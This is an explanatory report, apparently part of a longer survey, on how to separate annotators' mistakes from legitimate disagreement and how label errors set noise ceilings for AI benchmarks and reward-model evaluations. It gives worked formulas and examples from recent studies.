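When two raters disagree, one of them may have had a momentary lapse, or they may see the item differently every time. Repeats can help to separate these explanations. Suppose the first rater flags an item with probability p and the second with probability q, and all their answers are independent. They disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Their chances of changing their own answers are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these from the chance that they disagree leaves

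(p − q)²

If both raters flag an item 90% of the time, they disagree with each other as often as with themselves, 18% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is zero. If one flags it 90% of the time and the other 10%, each still disagrees with themselves 18% of the time, but they disagree with each other 82% of the time, a difference of 64 points. The average difference over all items measures how much of the raters' disagreement is stable.

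The calculation for Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators is as follows.

| | Disagreed with each other | Changed their own label, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 26.4% | 20.0% | 6.4 points |
| "Annoying" or not | 12.0% | 5.6% | 6.4 points |

Across all three labels, the annotators' disagreement with themselves could account for most of their disagreement with each other. With only 80 repeats each, the rest could be due to chance. For "annoying", about half of the disagreement is stable, although the true difference could be from about 2 to 10 points. The two annotators seem to find different uses annoying, since only 19 of the 66 uses that annoyed the second also annoyed the first.

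Markiewicz and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more with their own earlier labels than with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, averaged 0.44 within annotators and about 0.32 between them. Even 0.44 is low, so wavering or learning probably accounts for much of the disagreement as well.

Memory makes the stable part look too large, because raters who remember their first answers change fewer of them but still disagree with each other as often. Drift and learning can make it look too small. Raters can be inaccurate even when the difference is zero. If two people both misread the instruction the way Erik did, they would disagree with each other on 18% of items and each change 18% of their own answers, but only 66% of their answers would be right. If the difference is large, one rater may be repeating the same mistakes, or both may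 hold legitimate views, and asking them again won't show which.

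## Separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement

When two raters keep disagreeing, we can't tell whether either is making mistakes until we decide what counts as a mistake. Most of the methods so far assume that each item has one right answer, but two careful people can differ about whether a reply is rude or how soon a patient should see a doctor. If a method counts every such difference as an error, its estimated error rates will include legitimate disagreement.

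### The case for treating disagreement as information

Researchers use the term human label variation for cases where people label the same item differently for valid reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that this variation comes from real ambiguity and from differences between people, and "cannot and should not be eliminated". It cites research on two datasets of preferences between AI replies. People disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely annotation errors. Keeping only the majority's choice would hide the other disagreements and the differences in values behind them.

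Scoring a model against a single right answer can also be misleading. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predicted probabilities with the labels that 100 people had given each ChaosNLI item. When a Qwen model reasoned before answering the MNLI items in that dataset, its accuracy against the human label fell from 69% to 64%, but its probabilities moved closer to the spread of human labels.

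Forcing people to agree can even make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers sorted television shows by how violent they were and focused on getting high agreement. They got it, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

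### The case for calling some of it error

A rater can misapply a written standard. If a policy requires every answer about a medicine to mention its side effects, a rater who passes an answer that omits them is wrong, whatever her background or values. An item can also have unacceptable answers even when it has several acceptable ones. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that "strawberry" is a wrong label for a photo of a tree even if nobody knows what kind of tree it is.

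Kraus and Kroll want to preserve disagreement on subjective tasks, but they don't treat every response as equally valid, because all labelling includes some careless mistakes. They distinguish three kinds of task. On factual tasks, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is probably a mistake. Other tasks have a definable answer but leave room for doubt, such as saying what an unclear image shows. The most subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist language, depend on people's own beliefs and experiences. Disagreement on the last two kinds is usually a mixture of mistakes and real differences, so knowing the kind of task isn't enough to classify a particular disagreement.

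After reviewing 132 publications and interviewing 10 researchers, Harvey and colleagues identified five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look identical in the finished labels but need different remedies. More annotator training might reduce errors, for example, but it won't supply information that an item lacks.

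### Two definitions of error

In April 2026, Chew and colleagues proposed a framework that defines error in two ways. If Y is the label that annotator i gives to item j, then

error against a shared truth: Yᵢⱼ ≠ μⱼ

error against an individual truth: Yᵢⱼ ≠ μᵢⱼ

μⱼ is the one correct label for item j for everybody, and μᵢⱼ is the label that annotator i considers correct on reflection. They can differ because people have stable differences in how they read an item. A label that reflects an annotator's unusual but settled reading is therefore an error relative to μⱼ but not relative to μᵢⱼ.

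To use the second definition, researchers have to find out what each annotator thinks on reflection. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with the two-round dataset described in the first section. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences as "follows", "contradiction" or "neither", and could choose more than one label if they explained each. In the second round, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including her own, made sense for its label.

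In one item, the first sentence says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, and everyone later accepted this. One chose "contradiction" and later rejected it, although two of the others found it reasonable. The fourth chose "follows", which everyone later rejected, including the fourth annotator.

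Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation for it. The annotators stood by 89% of their 1,933 explanations, and 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) were errors by this rule. Without these errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each, partly because the researchers drew them from a collection of items on which people had already disagreed.

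Unpopular labels often weren't errors. Of the 100 labels that ChaosNLI's crowd had chosen least often, only 35 were errors by this definition. The judgments of the other three annotators predicted errors better, since 47 of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals from them were errors. A random selection of 100 labels would have contained about 15 errors.

The second look doesn't catch every mistake. For "neither" labels, 153 explanations were rejected by the annotator who wrote them or by most of that annotator's colleagues. In 92 of those cases, the annotator who wrote the explanation still accepted it. These annotators may have held a legitimate minority view or repeated the same misreading. The annotators also saw one another's explanations before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded to give up a defensible answer.

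Chew and colleagues fitted statistical models to these data using both definitions. They called an item ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it. Their estimates imply the following error rates for a typical annotator and item.

| Definition of error | One accepted label | Several accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the consensus | 6% | 35% |
| Annotator later rejects it | 8% | 6% |

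Ambiguity multiplies the odds of error by nine under the first definition but reduces them by about a third under the second. Much of this follows from the definitions. When an item has two accepted labels, anyone who chose the less popular one necessarily differs from the consensus. And an item often counts as ambiguous because people stood by different labels.

The individual error rate also depends on how self-critical people are. An annotator who approves all her own labels has an individual error rate of zero. In the fitted model, an annotator one standard deviation below average would reject about 2% of her own labels, and one a standard deviation above average would reject about 21%. The annotator who rejects more may have been more careless in the first round or stricter in the second.

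To help researchers choose between defining truth as shared or individual, Chew and colleagues modelled what determines whether one annotator accepts another's label. A shared truth is reasonable if acceptance depends mainly on the item, while individual truths fit better if it depends mainly on who wrote the label and who is judging whom. The variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.02 for label writers and 0.23 for pairings of writer and judge.

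The paper concludes that individual truths describe this task better, but calls the result evidence, not proof. The numbers seem more mixed. Items mattered four times as much as pairings, and the large variance between judges may only mean that some were stricter. The pairings also include annotators judging themselves, so part of the variance between pairings could come from people favouring their own work. With only four annotators, it is hard to say more.

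### Disagreements about myeloma records

An expert can also sort disagreements directly. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Some asked for a single fact, such as whether the patient was taking a certain drug, and others whether the patient qualified for a treatment. Two oncologists answered each question separately from the patient's records. They agreed on 326, and the researchers dropped 31 that nobody could answer. A senior haematologist settled the other 143 and classified them.

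| Type of disagreement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable answers, such as different wordings | 56 | 39% |
| Clinically insignificant | 52 | 36% |
| Clinically significant | 12 | 8% |
| Ambiguous question or records | 10 | 7% |
| Only one oncologist answered | 8 | 6% |
| Different levels of detail | 5 | 3% |

The clinically insignificant disagreements were still mistakes, because Moll and colleagues define them as cases where one oncologist made an error or omission that wouldn't change a treatment decision. Together with the 12 significant disagreements, they make 64 real conflicts, fewer than half of all disagreements.

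The estimated error rate depends heavily on which disagreements count as mistakes. As earlier sections showed, two raters' average error rate is at least half the share of items on which they disagree. For the 469 remaining questions, that minimum is 15% if all 143 disagreements count, 7% if only the 64 real conflicts count, and 1.3% if only the clinically significant ones count.

These figures depend on one haematologist, who also drafted the questions, and nobody checked how he classified the oncologists' disagreements. He also classified 115 cases in which an AI system's answer differed from the experts' final answer. He judged both answers defensible in 39 of them and the experts' answer wrong in 11. Scoring the system against the experts' answers would have counted all 50 as errors. He knew which answers were the system's, but an independent oncologist who reclassified 46 of the cases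 mostly agreed with him (kappa 0.67).

### Estimating ambiguity with a second group of people

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to divide a labeller's errors into those caused by an ambiguous task and those specific to the labeller in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. Their labellers were AI models, but one could apply the same calculation to a person. They used four education tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students who hadn't helped write the answer key labelled a sample of each task, using the same instructions as the models.

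The method treats the students' error rate as a measure of the task's ambiguity. If the students err at rate h and the model at rate m, then

error due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

and the rest of m is specific to the model. Xu and colleagues calculate this separately for answers that are one category away from the key, which suggest a blurred boundary, and for answers further away, which suggest a different understanding of the concept. Suppose the students are one category off on 10% of items and the model on 40%. The formula attributes 8 points of the model's error to the task and 32 to the model.

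When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, the model-specific part of the error rate fell, while the part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They take this as support for the method, but the formula tends to produce this pattern anyway. In the example, reducing the model's error rate from 40% to 20% would lower the model-specific part from 32 to 13.3 points, but the part due to the task only from 8 to 6.7.

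The formula also uses only the overall rates, so the result is the same whether the students and the model erred on the same items or on different ones. It counts any careless mistakes by the students as ambiguity, though the researchers tried to prevent these with training, breaks and unlimited time. It also assumes the answer key is right. It would be more informative to check whether people working separately choose the same alternative answer on the same items, and then ask them why.

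### Practical tests

Asking raters to explain their labels can show whether they missed a fact, misread the instructions or weighed the same facts differently. It is best to ask when they give the label, since a reason supplied later may not be the real one. This takes considerable time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about five minutes per item.

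Suppose 30% of raters consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it harmless and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If raters must choose one answer, the comment could get from 30% to 70% "toxic" votes, depending on what the remaining 40% pick, so the majority verdict can change without anyone changing their mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. A rater then makes an error when they mark a different set of answers from the one they would consistently endorse when paying attention. In the paper's test with five AI judges of toxicity, the judge selected by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

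*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar option to 20 emergency physicians, who used a four-level scale to judge how urgently people needed care. The physicians could mark two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. Five physicians rated each of 667 cases, and they still disagreed substantially on 217. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases agreed with the panel's median answer on only 6, so asking one more expert wouldn't have settled them. But some of the 217 disagreements may be due to physicians overlooking something.

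Kraus and Kroll suggest running a small pilot and asking whether a clearer task would remove the disagreements. Raters who change an answer during a discussion should give their reason, because it helps show whether the first answer was a mistake. If a rater realises that she overlooked an existing rule, her first answer was an error. If the organisation has to add a rule to settle the matter, both answers were acceptable under the old guideline. A rule can also produce agreement on something that the intended users wouldn't accept, as the television study shows.

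Suppose 70 of 100 raters from one region find a remark offensive, but only 30 of 100 from another do. Equal carelessness in both groups wouldn't produce such a gap. However, the gap doesn't prove that both views are legitimate. Chew and colleagues note that experts and novices can also form separate groups.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students score AI replies one at a time and also choose between the same replies in pairs. Only about a quarter of the items that caused sharp disagreement in one format also did so in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the item. But random slips could also explain the low overlap, since they would fall on different items each time. The students would have had to repeat one of the formats to separate the two explanations.

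### What each method can still measure

All the methods in this report can still be useful when several answers are acceptable, but the definition of an error has to change.

| Method | What should count as an error |
|---|---|
| Gold items | An answer that no careful reading supports |
| Planted errors | Missing a fault that breaks an explicit rule |
| Overlap between reviewers | Missing a fault that adjudicators confirm as a breach of the standard |
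| Expert adjudication | An answer outside the set that the experts accept |
| Agreement bounds | One of two answers that can't both be acceptable |
| Statistical models | A departure from the settled reading of the rater's group |
| Repeated judgments | A change between answers that the rater doesn't consider equally good |

Gold items and planted errors need the least adjustment, because the organisation can choose clear cases. The results show how often raters get those cases wrong, but not how well they handle borderline items. Overlap estimates need more care. If one reviewer objects to an answer's tone and the other legitimately doesn't mind it, the objection inflates the estimate of missed errors, as a false alarm would.

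Statistical models of hidden truth need the biggest change, because they usually assume that every item has one true class. Suppose Ana and Ben read a policy one way, Carla reads it in another equally defensible way, and all three apply their own reading perfectly. Ana and Ben always agree, and Carla agrees with each of them on 80% of items. The three-rater formula then gives Ana and Ben an accuracy of 100% and Carla 80%. If two people who share Carla's reading replaced Ana and Ben, the formula would give Carla 100%. An organisation that suspects such a split should fit the model separately to each group of raters, or add a class for items on which both answers are acceptable.

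## Noise ceilings of evaluation datasets

Raters' mistakes often end up in the answer keys that developers use to test AI systems. A system loses a point whenever it gives the right answer to a mislabelled item, so even a perfect system may score less than 100%. A dataset's noise ceiling is the highest score we can expect a system to reach, given the errors or variation in the dataset's labels.

*From Small to Large* (2026) cites research on ten widely used test sets, in which at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. At that error rate, a perfect system would score at most 96.7%. If 44% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, as Guo's corrected estimate suggests, its ceiling is much lower, at about 56%.

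### How label errors shrink the gaps between systems

Suppose the labels on a yes-or-no test are 90% accurate. A perfect system matches every right label and no wrong one, so it scores 90%. A less accurate system also scores points where it and the label are both wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, the formula for gold items with some wrong answers gives its score:

score = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

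where s is the system's true accuracy and a is the accuracy of the labels. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%.

If the true gap between two systems is 5 points and the labels are 90% accurate, the systems' scores differ by only 4 points. In general, the gap between two systems' scores is their true gap multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the labels. If the labels were 75% accurate, the gap would shrink by half.

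A smaller gap between two systems' scores takes more items to detect. When the systems give different answers to a yes-or-no item, exactly one gets the point, whether or not the label is right. The gap therefore varies by chance about as much as it would with perfect labels, but it is only 0.8 times as large, so detecting it takes about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many items.

Gaps shrink less when there are more possible answers, because a wrong system and a wrong label often give different answers. With four options and evenly spread errors, labels that are 90% accurate shrink gaps to 0.87 times their true size.

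This effect appears in real systems' scores when someone corrects the labels. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. They scored the same answers to 4,861 items against the original labels, an earlier team's corrections and their own further corrections.

| System | Original labels | Earlier corrections | Latest corrections |
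|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 9.2 points under the original labels to 12.9 under the latest ones, although neither model's answers changed. If the latest labels are right, the original ones counted correct answers from GPT-5.5 as wrong on at least a tenth of the items, so a perfect system would have scored at most about 90% under the original labels.

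The latest corrections may favour GPT-5.5. Three lexicographers changed 211 of the 363 labels they reviewed, but they reviewed only labels that at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed. However, Claude Fable 5, which came out after the researchers had chosen the items, gained 3.3 points from the same corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. Some of the 4,554 unreviewed labels may also be wrong. Five other model families unanimously disputed only 16 of them, but this check can't find mistakes that the models share with the labels.

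### Scores above the ceiling

SANDWiCH had the highest score on the original labels, but its score fell as the labels improved, so it must have matched more of the labels that were replaced than of the new ones. A system that makes the same mistakes as the labels can score higher than a more accurate system.

Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, give the general rule for yes-or-no items:

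measured error = true error + label error − 2 × share of items on which both are wrong

This is the equation from the section on agreement, written in terms of errors. The table applies it to four systems tested on labels that are 90% accurate.

| System | True accuracy | Both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Errors unrelated to the labels' errors | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
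| Errs only where the label is wrong | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Has learned all the labellers' mistakes | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The least accurate system ranks first, two places above the perfect one. A system can beat the ceiling only if the wrong labels it matches outnumber the correct labels it misses. On yes-or-no items, this means that more than half of its own errors are on mislabelled items. A score clearly above the ceiling therefore suggests that the system has learned the labels' mistakes, unless the ceiling estimate is too low.

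Chen and Le may have found a case of shared errors when they tested whether AI models can decide when an assistant should delete a stored fact about its user. A majority vote of three AI annotators, two of them Claude models, supplied many of the labels. On 27 uncertain cases, they compared these labels and Claude Sonnet 5's decisions with a human annotator's answers. By that standard, Claude was wrong on 10 cases, the majority labels were wrong on 11, and both were wrong on 7. Scored against the majority labels, Claude appeared to make only 7 errors (10 + 11 − 2 × 7). If the errors had been unrelated, it would have appeared to make about 13.

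However, the human annotator's answers may not be a reliable reference. The annotator spent a median of six seconds on each item and made the same delete-or-keep decisions as an AI agent whose labels the researchers had discarded. Chen and Le therefore call this analysis exploratory.

A system can also learn a test set's mistakes by memorising the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models for signs that they had memorised MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, such as being able to reconstruct its wrong answer options. On average, the models showed such signs on 72.5% of the sampled questions. A model that has also memorised the answer key will repeat any mistakes in it.

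### Why agreement between people is not the ceiling

A system can score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another. Mistakes by either of two people can lower their agreement, whereas only mistakes in the labels lower a perfect system's score. If the labels come from a majority vote, voting also removes some of the individual mistakes.

If each rater is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five raters is right on 94% of the items.

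| | Matches one rater | Matches a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater, 80% accurate | 68% | 77% |
| System, 90% accurate | 74% | 85% |
| Perfect system | 80% | 94% |

The raters agree with one another on 68% of items, but the ceiling is 80% against one rater and 94% against the majority. A system as accurate as a single rater would match the majority on 77% of items. Comparing that with the 68% would make the system look better than people, even though a sixth rater would also score 77%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites simulations from 2022 that also showed that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on a model's performance.

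*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), a study of AI-generated images, shows the same pattern. Four people and an AI judge rated, on a three-point scale, how well each of 168 images matched a description. Kappa averaged 0.531 between pairs of people, but was 0.729 between the judge and the majority rating of the four people. Against individual people, the judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581. Most of the judge's apparent advantage over people therefore came from comparing it with a majority instead of an individual.

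The judge had a bias that even these figures didn't show. In a second test on 40 prompts, it scored images made from a reference description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own reasoning, while two people found almost no difference (0.03 points). A judge that agrees well with a consensus can still compare two systems unfairly.

Overall agreement can also hide errors on clear items. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared labels from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, with five human labels for each of a set of MNLI sentence pairs. Across all pairs, people agreed with one another about as well as the model agreed with the majority (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 and 0.72). But on the 58% of pairs where all five people gave the same label, the model disagreed with them 11% of the time.

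The disputed items helped the model in the overall comparison with people. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, even a coin flip matches one of them, so on these items it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. Comparing the model with people on only the unanimous items would be unfair to the model, because people agree perfectly on those items by definition. But unanimous labels are probably mostly right, so most of the 11% on which the model disagreed with them are probably real errors.

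### Estimating the ceiling of a Tamil speech dataset

A team can estimate a ceiling by checking a sample of the labels. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) did this for a dataset of 18,485 pauses in Tamil phone calls. The task is to tell from the last eight seconds of speech whether the speaker has finished, so that a voice assistant can time its reply.

Simple rules produced the first labels, such as marking a pause in the middle of a transcript segment as unfinished. Santhoshkumar then had one person listen to 197 clips without seeing the labels. The rules matched the listener on only 70.1% of the clips, so a perfect detector would have scored about 70% on them. An AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, matched the listener on 97.5%, so Santhoshkumar used it to relabel the whole dataset.

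The AI's labels were less accurate where they differed from the rules.

| AI label and rule | Share of test set | Accuracy of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 62.3% | 99.3% |
| Disagree | 37.7% | 93.5% |

Weighting each accuracy by its share of the test set gives the ceiling:

0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The best detector scored 86.1%, 11 points below the 97.1% ceiling. If its errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, its true accuracy is about 88%. But it learned from labels that the same AI model produced, so it may share some of that model's mistakes. Santhoshkumar warns that a score much above 97.1% would mean that a detector was matching the labeller's errors.

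The percentages come from only 1 mistake in 135 clips where the labels agreed and 4 in 62 where they didn't. Allowing for chance, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%.

The listener heard each clip only once and could also make mistakes. On three clips, all seven AI models in the study contradicted the listener, and when Santhoshkumar listened again, the models were right. This check can't reveal mistakes that the listener and the models share. Santhoshkumar chose Gemini 3.7 Flash partly because it did well on these 197 clips, so its measured accuracy is slightly too high.

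### Items with several reasonable answers

So far, each item has had one right answer. But when people legitimately disagree, no single answer can match everyone's. Suppose 60% of people consider a comment rude. A system that predicts one randomly chosen person's answer can do no better than always saying "rude", which is right 60% of the time. Inoshita defines the ceiling for such a dataset as the share of people who give the most popular answer, averaged over all items.

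This ceiling applies only when the label is one person's answer. If the label is a majority vote, the best guess for this comment matches the label 65% of the time with three voters and 85% of the time with 25. Anyone who reports a ceiling therefore needs to state how many people produced each label.

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a limit when we know only how varied the answers are. It uses their entropy, H, which is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the answers become more varied. If there are K possible answers, a system's error rate e must satisfy

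H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability e. Suppose 60% of people say a message expresses anger, 30% say disappointment and 10% say neither. The entropy is about 1.30 bits, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 36%. The true minimum is 40%, since the best guess is "anger". Fano's limit is exact when there are only two possible answers but is often too optimistic when there are more.

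Both methods depend on how the whole population would answer, but most datasets have only a few labels per item. If three people judge the comment that 60% of people consider rude, they will all agree 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the most popular answer gets an average of 76% of their votes. A researcher who used these vote shares directly would put the ceiling at 76% instead of 60%.

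Few votes also make the entropy look too low, by roughly

(K* − 1) / (2n × ln 2)

bits, where n is the number of annotators and K* is the number of answers in effective use. With three annotators and five such answers, the shortfall is almost a full bit. Inoshita's main correction first estimates from the whole dataset how common near-unanimous and divided items are. It then combines this pattern with each item's own votes, so three matching votes no longer count as proof that everyone would agree.

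Inoshita applied several estimates to GoEmotions, a collection of texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. The emotions were grouped into seven classes.

| Estimate | Lowest possible error rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares, with estimated careless answers removed | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Vote shares as they are | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Highest corrected estimate | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Depending on the estimate of the ceiling, a widely used classifier with 61.2% accuracy could have 19 points left to gain or already be slightly above the ceiling. Inoshita treats a score above the ceiling as a sign of a possible problem, not as superhuman performance, because the ceiling may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the scoring methods may not match. The only conclusion that held under all the estimates was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

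### Ceilings for preference data

Developers usually train and test reward models on people's choices between two replies. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, they commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers the first reply is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the values of the two replies to that person. If the values differ by 3, the better reply wins 95% of the time, but if they differ by 0.5, it wins only 62% of the time. On a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a reward model that knew every value exactly would match one person's choices only 79% of the time.

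Agreement between annotators limits this ceiling without determining it. If two annotators agree on a share A of the pairs, the ceiling against one annotator's choice is between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is at the lower end of the range if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and at the upper end if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The formula assumes two options and annotators who choose independently and come from the same population. The same reasoning gives a range for labels decided by majority vote among five annotators.

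| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling against one annotator | Ceiling against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58–69% | 58–83% |
| 63% | 63–75% | 63–90% |
| 80% | 80–89% | 80–99% |

The last row uses the agreement rate that Corrada-Emmanuel cites for MT-Bench's human experts. An honest model might be unable to score 85% on such data, or it might be able to score much higher.

Designers agreed less often in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). Two groups of five professionals compared pairs of AI-generated designs on criteria such as typography and colour. All five agreed on 17.3% of the pairs, four on 36.1% and only three on the other 46.6%, so any two designers in a group agreed on about 58% of the pairs on average.

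Zhu and colleagues report two ceilings for predicting the majority vote of five designers. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of designers who sided with the majority. They describe it as one designer's accuracy against the other four, but their formula includes that designer's own vote. Excluding that vote and counting ties as half correct gives about 60%. The second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect model would match every majority of four or five and guess at random when the vote was 3–2.

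They consider any score above 78% suspect, but the true ceiling may be higher, because a good model could do better than chance on the 3–2 pairs. If opinion split about 69 to 31 on every pair, the best guess would match the majority of five 83% of the time. That split would also produce roughly the shares of unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 votes that they observed. A model that learned these five designers' individual tastes could do better still. The best model they trained scored only 61.1%, well below all of these ceilings except the 60% for a single designer.

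### What reward-model benchmarks show

Many benchmarks don't use raw votes. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), AI judges scored research reports, and people then checked which report in each group was best. The people agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded cases that remained unresolved. Neither figure is the ceiling for the finished benchmark, because discussion may have corrected mistakes or spread them, and discarding unresolved cases removed some of the hardest comparisons. A reward model could therefore score well above 85% without having learned any labelling errors, but its score would be little evidence of how well it judges close comparisons.

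Other benchmarks avoid votes by deliberately making one item in each pair worse. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests reward models for video, people matched the expected answer on 84% to 100% of 45 pairs, depending on the kind of alteration. They beat the best reward model on every kind, although the narrowest lead, 84% to 80.5%, could be due to chance. But 84% isn't a ceiling here either, because a model could detect alterations that people overlook. If the goal is to predict what people prefer, a higher score might not be an improvement, since people may not mind those alterations.

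Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, planted one flaw in one of two conversations and asked 21 AI judges to find it. A human audit showed that label errors were concentrated in the pairs the judges found hardest, so the researchers removed those pairs. This raises the dataset's noise ceiling but may also remove correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for current judges.

When each pair has only one vote, the noise ceiling can't be estimated from agreement between voters, but a model's high score still gives some information about it. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs for which people had chosen a clear winner. The better model predicted the human choice 87.5% of the time for mathematics and 73.9% for coding. If it hadn't seen the votes, the ceilings are probably at least about that high. The lower score for coding could mean either that the model is worse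 at judging code or that people's choices about code are harder to predict.

The ceiling also depends on what information the model has about the person choosing. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that disagreement in human ratings often forms distinct clusters instead of small variations around an average. Suppose half of all users always prefer the shorter of two replies and the other half always prefer the longer one. A model can predict every choice if its input identifies the user's group, but at most 50% of choices otherwise.
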